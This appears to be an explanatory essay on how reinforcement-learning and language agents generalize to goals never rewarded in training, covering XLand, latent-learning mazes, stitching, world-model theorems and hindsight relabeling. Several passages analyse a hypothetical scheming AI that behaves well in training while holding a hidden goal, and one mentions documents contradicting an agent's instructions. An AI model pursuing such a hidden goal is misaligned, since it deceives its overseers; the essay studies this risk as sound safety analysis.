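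The humanoid controller Meta Motivo also performed worse than fully trained specialists. In both projects, one network could handle a great many goals, but it performed substantially worse than a network trained for a single goal could. Meta Motivo's larger version came closer to the specialists, so the gap may shrink as networks grow, though two sizes of one controller are weak evidence for a trend.

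AdA could make up some of the difference through practice within an episode. On the task with the hidden rule for making a black cube, after eight trials it did almost as well as a version that had received extra training on the test tasks. This practice doesn't change the weights, but it takes a few minutes on each new task and works only for differences that AdA's training prepared it to discover.

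### The training bill

The single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps, after its teacher had trained for 25 billion. If each step is one decision, this comes to about 530 years of play. Training took five weeks on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips, and AdA was still improving at the end. These figures don't include the failed experiments, the other versions or the work of building XLand.

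Dividing AdA's total training by 10⁴⁰ tasks would give practically zero per task, but that figure would mean little because AdA never trained on most of them. Even the pool of 25 billion tasks was far more than it could try. The shortest trial lasts 75 steps, so 100 billion steps allow at most 1.3 billion trials. If every trial had used a different task, AdA would have seen only about 5% of the pool. It actually saw a much smaller share because it repeated tasks.

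Training taught the agents to see, move, remember, experiment and use the relations from which the designers built the goals. As with new targets for the Fetch arm, a new combination of those relations then required almost no extra training, but a new skill, such as using one object to push another, would probably have required many more training tasks.

XLand could supply so much practice because its worlds were easy to generate and reset. Zhu points out that real environments often lack both easy resets and accurate simulators. One possible substitute is a *world model*, a network that learns from videos or robot recordings to predict what will happen next. An agent could practise on the model's predictions. This could reduce the practice needed on real robots, but collecting the recordings and training the model would also take work. Any mistake in the model's predictions could affect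 every goal the agent practised with it.

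## Reaching goals that were never rewarded in training

XLand's agents could immediately pursue new combinations of familiar relations, but they lacked skills they had rarely needed in training. A goal that was never rewarded in training can be new in at least four ways, and an agent that handles one kind of novelty may fail at another.

| Kind of new goal | Example for a robot arm |
|---|---|
| Nearby goal | Push a box to a point 2 centimetres from a training target |
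| Recombined goal | Put a cube in a drawer, after training on opening drawers and on moving cubes around a table |
| Passed-by goal | Touch a lamp that stood beside many training targets but was never a target itself |
| New kind of goal | Find out which of two cubes is heavier, after training only on positions |

Most successes so far involve goals that are close to the trained ones or recombine them. Schaul and colleagues' network did poorly on goals in a held-out room, which the agent had passed by in training but had never been rewarded for reaching.

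A schemer's hidden goal would mostly resemble a passed-by goal, because the system would have encountered what the goal involves, at least in descriptions, but never been rewarded for bringing it about. Such a goal might arise through goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue something that merely went along with reward in training. It would also partly be a recombined goal, since the system would probably know some of the steps towards it from other work. The comparison is imperfect because a schemer behaves well in training for the sake of its hidden goal, so the goal already affects what it does. In experiments on passed-by goals, the goal has no effect on the agent until the test.

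### Latent learning in rats and in networks

Blodgett introduced the idea of *latent learning* in 1929, and Tolman developed it in 1948, to explain how rats behaved in mazes. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) recount in *Latent learning* that rats ignored any food or water they came across when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, but rushed to the right place when they were later hungry or thirsty in the same maze. The rats had learned where the food and water were before they needed them. Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps store memories of particular episodes, impaired this ability in some experiments but not in others.

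Lampinen and colleagues tested artificial agents in a similar way. Each maze has small rooms connected by doors, with 20 objects spread among the rooms. The agent sees only the 5 by 5 squares around it, and its goal is to reach a particular object. In each maze, 15 objects were targets in training. The agent passed the other 5 many times but never had to go to them. These 5 differed from maze to maze, so if a red sphere was never a target in one maze, the agent had presumably had plenty of practice at recognizing one and walking to it in others.

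One agent learned from images by reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes. Under the researchers' sampling rule, some mazes came up much more often than others, and the most common one accounted for about one episode in nine. A second agent learned by imitation to predict each next step on the best route to a target, in 100 smaller mazes drawn with text characters.

Both agents did much worse on the 5 objects they had only passed by in training than on the 15 they were trained to reach, even though the tests with trained objects used new starting points. The reinforcement learning agent was tested in the mazes it had visited most often, so it had had many chances to learn where everything was. The few successes on passed-by objects may overstate what the agents had learned, because an agent can sometimes find an object just by wandering until it comes into view.

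The researchers then trained agents that also received records of a few past episodes along with each task. These records went into the network's *context*, the input it can use when choosing an action. An oracle, a program that already knew which episodes were relevant, chose the episodes. For the imitation agent, it picked episodes from the same maze that included the target object and started near the agent's position. With these records, both kinds of agent reached the passed-by objects significantly more often, but still much less often than the objects they were trained to reach. Without an oracle, an agent would also have to find the right episode itself, so the gain could be smaller.

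### Why the weights were not enough

Lampinen and colleagues explain the result by how training changes the weights. Suppose the agent passes a red sphere on its way to a blue pyramid. Training adjusts the weights so that the network makes these moves when the blue pyramid is the target. It doesn't train the network to choose the right moves when the red sphere is the target, because the red sphere is never the target in this maze. In the researchers' notation, the agent learns f(x, t), the right action after experience x when the target is t. This doesn't teach it f(x, t′) for another target t′, even if it has learned to reach t′ elsewhere.

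When the record of the walk is in the context, the network can use the sphere's position. The agent has already learned to reach something it saw earlier in an episode, and it can apply the same skill to the record.

Both agents also trained to reproduce what they observed, so the scenery affected their training. Their weights may have held information about where the spheres were, but in a form that did not help them choose actions.

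The agent also had to learn to use a context. In the original reinforcement learning setup, each episode had five targets in a row in the same maze, so remembering what the agent had passed on the way to one target could help it reach the next. When the researchers trained an agent on single-target episodes, it failed to reach the passed-by objects even with the right records. Training on 100 mazes instead of 3,072 also made that agent much worse at reaching them.

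The same problem appears in language models. In one test, a model learned 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaces 40 symbols with others. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in the encoding exercises. The model could recite the full definition, and it could encode the missing symbols if the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, its success rate was close to zero. In another test, a model learned 20,000 facts such as "dax are fiercer than fep", along with the reversals of 19,800 of them, such as "fep are meeker than dax". It failed on almost all of the remaining 200 reversals.

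Retrieving the right documents largely solved both text problems. But when no training document contained both a definition and its use, or both a fact and its reversal, retrieval raised success to only about 6% on the codebooks and 12% on the reversals. A much larger batch size did not help either model without retrieval.

Models can sometimes get an answer from their weights if related facts point to it. In a test with more natural text, where similar things shared many attributes, even the model without retrieval did fairly well on reversed facts that were missing from training. If every other bird in the data has wings, for example, a model can guess that an eagle does too. This kind of inference also makes goals that the system passed in training but never pursued easier to reach when they resemble goals it has pursued.

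### Using passed-by states as training goals

Whether an agent learns about the things it passes also depends on the training method. Kaelbling's DG table would probably do well in these mazes because every move updates the distances to all squares. Hindsight relabeling would also help whenever the agent reached one of the 5 objects on its way to another target. Lampinen and colleagues used neither method. They point out that adding training examples for other goals requires someone to estimate in advance which goals will matter, whereas a stored episode can be used once the goal is given.

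Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) show that an agent can learn a lot from the states it passes on the way to a single goal. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, they gave a simulated robot arm one example of a goal state, such as a lid lying on a box, and commanded that goal in every attempt. The arm received no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. When it moved at random, it never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at any of three tasks. With contrastive RL, it first succeeded after an average of about 3,200 attempts at placing the lid, 9,300 at moving a block to another bin and 15,900 at putting a peg into a hole.

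Long before it succeeded at the task, the arm learned to move its hand around, then to nudge the object, and finally to pick it up. Some of its behaviour had no obvious connection with the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. Once it could do the task, it usually still succeeded when the researchers shifted the object by a few centimetres at the start.

The arm always pursued the same goal, but its value network learned from all the states the arm reached, as is usual in contrastive RL, and its policy trained on randomly chosen goals. Success fell when the researchers trained the policy only on the commanded goal. So the states the arm passed through helped it learn to reach that goal.

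Commanding the single hard goal worked better than commanding a human-designed mixture of easy and hard goals. This is the opposite of what Andrychowicz and colleagues found with hindsight experience replay, where varied targets sped up learning. A standard algorithm that relabeled passed-by states as training goals rarely reached the single goal, so relabeling was not enough by itself. Contrastive RL lost its advantage when one network processed the state, action and goal together instead of embedding the goal separately. Liu and colleagues do not have a full explanation for this.

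The experiment measured success only on the commanded goal. An arm that has learned to grasp a lid probably has much of the skill it needs to put the lid somewhere else, but the experiment did not test whether it would do so on command.

### Joining pieces of separate attempts

Relabeling usually pairs a state with goals from the same attempt. If one attempt leads from the kitchen to the hall and another leads from the hall to the garden, neither contains both the kitchen and the garden. Getting from the kitchen to the garden requires *stitching*, which *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) defines as reaching a goal from a state when training contained both, but never together.

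Q-learning can stitch recordings together because each update uses the estimated value of the next state. With the garden as the goal, the second recording gives the hall a high value, which in turn raises the values along the route from the kitchen. Many newer methods skip this bootstrapping and imitate the recorded actions, using goals relabeled from the same recording.

To test imitation, Ghugare and colleagues made maze recordings in which each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, then asked agents to travel between regions. They needed new recordings because an older benchmark meant to test stitching already had most of its test pairs in the training data. Two imitation methods struggled with the new test, and one of them hardly improved when given ten times as much data or more network layers.

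Changing the goals in the training data did improve success on five of the six maze tasks. The researchers took a recorded action and its goal, found a state near that goal in another recording, and used a later state from that second recording as the new goal. In the example, an action recorded on the way to the hall is now used to teach the agent to reach the garden. This method depends on a good measure of which states are near each other, because two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close in a straight line but far apart for the agent. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds stitching to imitation by instead estimating the probability of reaching the goal and favouring actions that increase it.

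Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) asked whether stitching needs bootstrapping. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, they trained agents to pick up boxes on a grid and put them down at their targets. In the first test, the agents trained only on moving all the boxes from one quarter of a 6 by 6 grid to a neighbouring quarter. They then had to move the boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter, which they could do by combining two of the moves they had practised.

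DQN almost always succeeded with one box, but its success rate fell as the number of boxes grew, reaching zero with four. Methods without bootstrapping did badly even with one. Failures with several boxes often began when the agent carried one box ahead to the final quarter and left others behind, creating an arrangement it had never seen. A single box cannot be spread out this way. Four boxes can lie on 36 squares in 58,905 ways, and only about a fifth of those arrangements fit within two neighbouring quarters.

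The second test used a 5 by 5 grid with three boxes. In training, one box always started on its target, so the agent had to move only two. In the test, it had to move all three. This time, every arrangement of boxes the agent could encounter was familiar from training, and only the combination of arrangement and goal was new. DQN did almost as well as in training, and so did contrastive RL, which does not bootstrap. A larger value network narrowed the remaining gap for methods with and without bootstrapping.

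Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size mattered more for stitching than the choice between the two kinds of method. Ghugare and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra layers had no effect, but their larger network imitated fixed recordings, while the agents on the grid learned values and collected their own data. Size may therefore help only when the training method gives the network something useful to learn.

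### Goals farther away than any in training

A goal can also be unfamiliar only because it is far away. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) prove that an agent that acts optimally between any two states less than some distance c apart can also reach goals farther away. They assume that actions have predictable results and that the agent chooses the action with the smallest distance to the goal, where the distances form a quasimetric.

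The proof repeatedly doubles the distance over which the agent can reach goals. Suppose the agent can already reach any goal less than c away, and a new goal is slightly less than 2c away. Pick a waypoint on the best route that is less than c from both the agent and the goal. With a quasimetric, an action that is best for reaching the waypoint is also best for reaching the goal. The agent can therefore reach any goal within 2c, and the same argument extends this to 4c, 8c and so on. If c is 10 steps, five doublings extend the range to 320 steps.

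The theorem assumes that the agent already makes short trips optimally everywhere, including around the distant goal, but trained networks make errors. Myers and colleagues report that existing quasimetric methods generalize to longer distances in complex environments, but quasimetric RL almost always failed in Dutenhefner and colleagues' giant humanoid maze. On the box-moving grid, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that a quasimetric made contrastive RL worse, possibly because every trip there takes as many steps in reverse, so there is no need to represent distances that differ by direction.

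Small errors in the values are also most misleading far from the goal, as in Dutenhefner and colleagues' mazes. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added such errors when calculating values along expert routes through a giant maze, and the values often decreased on steps towards the goal.

Their remedy starts with a model that learns from recordings which states tend to follow each action. Given a goal, it rewards actions according to how close those future states are to the goal, so the agent doesn't have to arrive before it gets a reward. Under certain assumptions about the environment and the recordings, these rewards don't change which policy is best. Across 13 long tasks, including mazes and object manipulation, the algorithm performed 2.2 times as well as it did when rewarded only for arriving. The tests used distant goals rather than goals the agent had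 only passed by, but the model learns about every state in the recordings, including those the recorded agent wasn't trying to reach.

### Goals outside the recorded range

Stitching and long trips both involve goals in places that the training data covers. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested goals outside those places in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-Conditioned RL?* In one of their data sets, a Fetch arm pushes boxes only on the right side of a table, and the test includes targets on the left. They compared methods on 9 tasks with goals like those in the training data and 17 with goals or starting positions outside its range.

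| Method | Success on familiar goals (%) | Success on unseen goals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 59.5 | 21.7 |
| Imitation with relabeling | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| DDPG with relabeling | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| CQL with relabeling | 68.7 | 46.5 |
| GOAT | 90.3 | 67.9 |

CQL is a form of Q-learning that gives low values to actions missing from the recordings. GOAT, Yang and colleagues' method, imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected and ignoring the worst. It also trains several value networks and gives more weight to combinations of state and goal for which their estimates differ, since these combinations tend to be rare in the data.

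The weighting towards better actions made the largest difference, raising success on unseen goals from 29% to 53% when the researchers added it to imitation with relabeling. A simpler experiment suggests why. An agent had to move to points on a plane, and all its training goals lay on the upper half of a circle. The best policy in every direction is to head straight for the goal. Plain imitation learned this rule from clean recordings and could then reach goals on the lower half too, but with noisy recordings it copied the noise and failed.

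GOAT's success on unseen goals depended on the movement. When the arm only had to move its gripper to the unseen side of the table, it reached 99% of targets. When it had to push a box there from the familiar side, it succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 96% for targets on the familiar side. When it had to slide a puck to targets farther away than any in the recordings, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 77% for nearer targets. A longer slide needs a harder hit, and the recordings may have contained few hard hits. In all these tasks, the arm still has to bring something to a position, so none of them tests a new kind of goal.

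Earlier training can also shorten later training on unseen goals. Most agents trained on recordings of one side of the table needed less practice to master the whole table than an agent starting from scratch, and GOAT needed the least. Plain imitation with relabeling barely reduced the practice needed. Yang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the value networks, which GOAT trains and this form of imitation does not.

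### What separates success from failure

More data and larger networks helped in some of these experiments but made little difference in others. How training used the states that agents passed along the way explains more of the variation in results. The agents that did best had learned which actions lead to many different states, or a rule that worked for every goal. Lampinen and colleagues' agents saw the 5 objects just as clearly, but their training never connected those objects with the actions needed to reach them.

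An agent also has to know how to handle every situation on its route to the goal. DQN could combine familiar skills when all the arrangements of boxes were familiar too. When a few badly placed boxes led to unfamiliar arrangements, it failed completely, even though it knew the goal and each skill the goal required.

The last steps toward a hidden goal would probably be the hardest. A system could use well-practised skills while its route to the hidden goal overlapped with routes to trained goals, but a schemer that behaves well throughout training never practises the steps after the routes separate. It might partly compensate by drawing on relevant information in its context, as the agents with retrieved episodes did. Still, unless training had included similar goals for other reasons, the system would probably be less competent at its hidden goal than at the goals it was trained on.

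## What a policy for many goals must know about its environment

Lampinen and colleagues' maze agents had seen where objects were but could not use this knowledge to reach them. For agents that do reach many goals, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that is good enough at a broad set of goals with several steps determines an approximate model of the environment, even if nobody designed the agent to have one. This result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal picture of its surroundings.

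A world model here means an estimate of every *transition probability* P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The sixteen-square grid has 16 × 4 × 16 = 1,024 of these. They are all 0 or 1 if moves always work, but on an icy square a move east might succeed only 70% of the time.

### Depth and failure rate

The simplest goals in the theorem are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next time step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these simple goals, and its *depth* n is the number of simple goals in the sequence. Some goals can be met in more than one way. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest alternative.

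The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal in 80% of attempts, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it in at least 72%. The agent has to meet this standard for every goal up to depth n, so a single goal at which it always fails raises δ to 1.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and choose its actions without randomness. Several environments from earlier sections don't meet these conditions. For example, the agent can't get back out of the chasm in XLand, and AdA doesn't see all the rules of its world.

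### A choice that reveals a probability

Suppose an observer wants to know how often a move east works on the icy square. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- move north first, then try the icy move ten times and succeed at most k times
- move south first, then try the icy move ten times and succeed more than k times.

The agent has to return to the icy square after each try, but it has no deadline, so it can always get there. Its skill at finding the way doesn't affect its chances. Only the first move matters, because it commits the agent to one of the alternatives. The observer can read that move from the policy at each value of k, without waiting for the agent to carry out the rest.

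If the icy move works 70% of the time, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | South |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | South |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | North |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | North |

An optimal agent switches from south to north at k = 7, so the observer estimates P as 7/10. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, since the worse choice never gives it 90% of the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

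Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole model. With ten tries each, the grid requires about 10,000 goals. The agent only has to be competent at these goals, a tiny fraction of all possible goals of the same depth.

### How accurate the model is

Each try adds two steps to the depth, one for making the move on the right square and one for the result, and the first move adds one more. Ten tries therefore correspond to a depth of 21. In terms of depth, the error in the estimate of P is at most

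√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives

- at n = 11: √(0.5 / (10 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.24
- at n = 101: √(0.5 / (100 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.07.

At a depth of 11, the estimate could be anywhere between 0.26 and 0.74, so the policy may reveal very little. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 that can handle goals of depth 901 has the same limit of 0.07, because achieving such long goals even a tenth as often as an optimal agent requires precise knowledge.

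Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.01, the limit at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is more than P. So the agent may act as if the event never happens and still meet every condition of the theorem. It could then be unable to achieve a new goal that depends on this event.

### Goals with a single step

Richens and colleagues' second theorem concerns agents that are only good at goals they must achieve at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy may not let us infer any bound on any transition probability. To choose between east and north, the agent only has to know which is likelier to reach the target, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. The either-or goals avoid this problem by comparing successes and failures of the same move. Even with a single try, the agent's choice between the two shows whether P is above or below a half.

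Neither theorem applies usefully to most goals in the earlier sections. Reaching the top right square eventually, for example, is a goal of depth 1, for which the first theorem gives no useful limit, and the second covers only the next step. Without a deadline, such a goal requires hardly any knowledge, because a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach every square, so its failure rate is 0. Discounting and time limits push an agent to find short routes, and Kaelbling's table of distances holds a lot of information about the grid, but the first theorem does not measure how much an agent must know to be fast.

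*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows how much information a policy for one goal provides about its environment. If all transition probabilities are equally plausible beforehand and almost every environment has exactly one best policy, learning that policy provides log₂ m bits per state, where m is the number of actions. With 16 states and 4 actions, this is 32 bits, exactly enough to write down one action for each state. That is far too little to determine the environment's 1,024 transition probabilities, even roughly, so most of the information in the first theorem has to come from the agent's competence at many goals.

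### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' first actions alone. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in these estimates was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most.

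None of the agents met the theorem's main condition, because each failed completely at some goals. Still, as the agents became able to handle deeper goals with a low average failure rate, the estimates improved at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests an agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal for the method to work.

However, these agents were designed to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The method had no access to that model, so recovering it from the agents' choices was a real test of the method. But the experiment could not show whether a network not designed to have a model would contain one.

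The recovered model also seems to have been about as accurate as the agents' own. Raising the maximum depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error of the best-trained agents only slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031. Their 10,000 training steps gave them about 100 observations of each action in each state. A frequency estimated from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03 if the true value is near 0.2, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models.

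### Average competence and random choices

Two extensions from 2026 relax the theorem's conditions. Nayebi (2026) proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a low average failure rate on the either-or goals is enough to guarantee a low average error, which fits the experiment. The guarantee is weaker in that part of the possible error depends on the average failure rate and doesn't shrink with more tries. Longer goals can therefore no longer make up for frequent failure.

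Nayebi's result also covers agents that choose at random, as does the result in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026). Cifuentes still requires the agent to do well at every goal, and needs δ to be below a half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between north and south gets at least half of the best possible success rate, yet we can learn nothing about the environment from its choices.

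Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Each of these goals can be met by only two sequences, such as three successes in a row or ten failures in a row. The original goals allow successes and failures in any order, so a single goal can include an enormous number of sequences.

### Agents that cannot see everything

Cifuentes's version holds even if the agent cannot see which state it is in, provided that the goals refer to the true states. A blindfolded robot can wander at random until it has tried the icy move ten times, so it only has to pick the right first move. The goals in the proof therefore mainly test whether an agent can judge which of two outcomes is more likely, and barely test whether it can find its way.

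The result depends on how the goals are worded. If they refer to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the agent can follow the best policy without knowing the transition probabilities. Cifuentes also suspects that the result could fail if the agent were penalized for delay, since wandering at random would no longer be the best way to reach the icy square.

Nayebi instead asks what an agent must remember when some of the state is hidden. The agent bets on whether a fixed series of actions will produce a certain observation. Suppose it can arrive at the same view in two ways, and the observation follows 80% of the time after one and 20% after the other. An agent that remembers how it got there can win 80% of its bets, while one that treats the two cases alike wins 50% on average if they are equally common. An agent must therefore remember the difference to keep its failure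 rate on such bets low.

But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction its goals never test. In Lampinen and colleagues' mazes, for example, no goal tested the positions of objects that were never targets.

### New goals and new environments

A model of transition probabilities is enough to plan for any goal about the same states, but it may not be enough if the environment changes. Suppose a lamp and a motor in a machine tend to switch on together. The transition probabilities can be the same whether the lamp controls the motor or the motor controls the lamp. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which is true while the machine stays as it is, but it needs that knowledge to plan after someone cuts the wire between them.

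Richens and colleagues combined their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changed environments. They concluded that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to new goals. This gives a mathematical reason to expect swapping the goal to be easier than changing the task, at least in how much the agent has to know.

### Having information and being able to use it

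If an agent meets the theorem's conditions, an observer could extract its model of the environment and use it to plan for a new goal without further experience of that environment. The policy must therefore contain knowledge that is useful for every goal. This supports part of the case that goals are easy to change, since a broadly competent system wouldn't have to relearn how its world works.

In this procedure, though, the observer extracts the model and plans with it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, which the agent may not use to plan. They suggest that a model learned from a few simple tasks could, in principle, support any other task, but the theorem does not show that the agent itself could use it that way.

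A designer could write a separate list of moves for each of the roughly 10,000 either-or goals on the grid and put the lists in one table. If the lists are good, an observer can recover an accurate model from the table. Yet no two goals share an entry, and the table has no moves for a goal that isn't on it. The theorem depends only on which action the policy chooses for each goal, so it applies equally to this table and to a network that plans with a single shared model. It therefore can't show that a system stores its knowledge of the world separately from its goals.

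Zhu notes that people use the term "world model" loosely, and that even an ordinary policy can count as containing one implicitly. The table would qualify in that sense. For a new goal input to work without retraining, the network must be able to use its knowledge for that goal, which is a much stronger requirement than containing it implicitly.

The theorem describes a finished policy and doesn't cover how training produced it or would change it, so it also can't be used to predict how hard retraining would be. A network with a shared model might learn a new goal from a few examples, while one that works like the table might have to learn it from scratch, even though an observer could recover the same model from both.

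## Language agents that receive their goals as text

A language model that follows instructions also takes its goal as an input. With the same weights, it can sort a list, summarize a contract or book a train, depending on the prompt. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) spells out the correspondence with goal-conditioned reinforcement learning.

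| Goal-conditioned policy | Language model |
|---|---|
| Goal | The instruction, such as "Give the sentiment of the following sentence" |
| State | The text to work on and everything the model has written so far |
| Action | The next token (a word or part of a word) |
| Next state | The same text with that token added |

In a chat, the state is the conversation. If the model works as an *agent*, using tools such as a web browser, the state also includes the tools' results, and the dynamics depend on how the websites and programs respond.

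Language agents usually train on many goals in two stages. In *instruction tuning*, the model learns from written instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses to many prompts, and people, another model or a checking program determine which ones are rewarded. Most of the model's knowledge comes from an earlier stage, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text.

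### What a prompt leaves open

A prompt usually describes a goal without giving a way to measure progress towards it. The instruction "tidy the kitchen", for example, doesn't include a test for whether the kitchen is tidy, whereas a program can check whether the Fetch arm has reached its target.

An instruction also leaves out a lot, including limits that the agent has to infer. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space presumably wants to keep their photographs, even if they don't say so.

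The Fetch arm and the XLand agents had a separate input for the goal, but a language model receives its goal and its state as one sequence of tokens, so it has to work out which parts of the text are instructions to follow. A later message or a document the agent reads can contradict the first instruction. Some instructions conflict with dispositions from training, such as a tendency to protect private data.

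### Relabeling failures with new instructions

Zhang and colleagues' method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, replaces the instruction, much as Hindsight Experience Replay replaces a missed target with the place where the box stopped. The model first answers a set of questions, with some randomness so that its answers vary. A script then checks each answer and writes an instruction that fits it, and the model trains to give that answer in response to the new instruction. The method alternates between collecting answers and training on them.

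The script checked only whether an answer was correct. In one question, the model must count the fruits in a list of nine objects, six of which are fruits. If it answers five, the new instruction amounts to a request for a wrong answer. Learning to give wrong answers on request is much less useful than learning to push a box to a different spot, but it may still help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to make each answer likelier under its own instruction than under others, so that it wouldn't learn to ignore instructions.

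On 12 reasoning tasks, the method outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by 11.2% and a method that learned only from correct answers by 32.6%. Overall, it did about as well as ordinary training on the right answers.

An agent's failed attempt usually still contains something worth learning. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit. The agent has failed at the original task, but its comparison of the suppliers is complete and correct. Ding's program discards attempts with serious reasoning errors and lists what each remaining attempt achieved. One language model then writes an instruction that the attempt satisfies, and a second, from a different developer, checks it. The recorded actions stay the same. Human raters judged about 97% of the new instructions for web tasks to be correct.

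Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at tasks on test websites, and the program found acceptable instructions for 71.5% of the failures. On 200 other tasks, models trained on the successes and the relabeled failures succeeded 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points more often than models trained on the successes alone. On a second benchmark, which tests software tool use, the gains were 7.6 to 11.4 points. Models trained on the same failures without relabeling did at least 12 points worse than models trained with the relabeled failures, so the improvement didn't come from the extra data alone.

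Relabeling all 3,000 attempts cost $2.98, so it's a cheap way to get more training goals from existing experience. However, Ding tested older models, such as GPT-4o, and the gains may not carry over to stronger ones. In one family of models, the gain was largest at 14 billion weights and slightly smaller at 72 billion.

Relabeled attempts can also go into a memory that the agent consults. ECHO, a 2025 method that Ding compares with AgentHER, rewrites both the goals and the steps of past attempts for such a memory. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabeling to build a knowledge base for agents. Relabeling a failure as a success turns the warning it would have produced into a recommendation. Relabeling raised the share of successful examples from half to about two thirds, and agents' success rates improved on every benchmark.

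Robotics researchers have mostly used relabeling with words to enlarge collections of recordings, so that a robot can follow a wider range of instructions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead applies it while a robot practises one task it can't yet do. The robot trains on whatever it did accomplish in its failed attempts, in the hope that what it learns will carry over to the original task.

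### Instructions in unfamiliar games

In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team describes an agent that plays 3D video games by following instructions. It sees only the screen and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse. To build it, the team trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model, on recordings of human play and then with reinforcement learning.

For some of the human recordings, one person played freely, then watched the recording and described what they had done. These descriptions became the instructions, which is a form of hindsight relabeling. In other recordings, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out. The team considers these recordings more accurate about cause and effect, since a description written afterwards may differ from what the player was trying to do.

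Without this training, Gemini could hardly play. Across ten environments, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even though the team worked hard on the prompts. Gemini had learned a great deal about games from text, but it couldn't use this knowledge to choose the right keystrokes. After training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human performance in many of the environments, though it was still much worse than people at combat.

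The team then tested both agents in two games that neither had trained on. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with 2 for SIMA 1. It also did better in ASKA, a Viking survival game. Both games are hard for beginners. People who had never played them succeeded in 19% of first attempts at a selection of the tasks in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 26 categories, because an agent can complete a task in a category without succeeding every time. Gemini's training data also probably included a lot of text about Minecraft and less about ASKA, which came out only in 2024.

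SIMA 2 could follow some instructions unlike any in its game training. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it generated a note that this meant the red house, then went there. It also followed instructions in French and Mandarin, and one made up of an axe emoji and a tree emoji, although all its game training was in English. SIMA 2 doesn't generate such notes at every step, so an indirect instruction can take more computation than a direct one.

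Learning the new skills weakened some of Gemini's old ones. The team mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the game recordings to limit the damage, but SIMA 2 still scored 8% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test. The team calls these losses modest, but they are a clear case of interference.

SIMA 2 could also improve at an unfamiliar game without human demonstrations. The researchers gave it a fixed set of tasks in ASKA and used another Gemini model to score its attempts. At first, it passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training on these scored attempts, it scored above the pass mark on all of them. The scores depend on Gemini's judgement, which the team had calibrated against human preferences. In a separate run, Gemini also chose the tasks, and the resulting agent got much further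 in the game, building a shelter within an hour.

### Robots that follow instructions

A robot can succeed at a task without using its instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot model that was trained on camera images alone and never given instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the image was usually enough to identify the task. A high success rate on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that changing the instruction would change the robot's behaviour.

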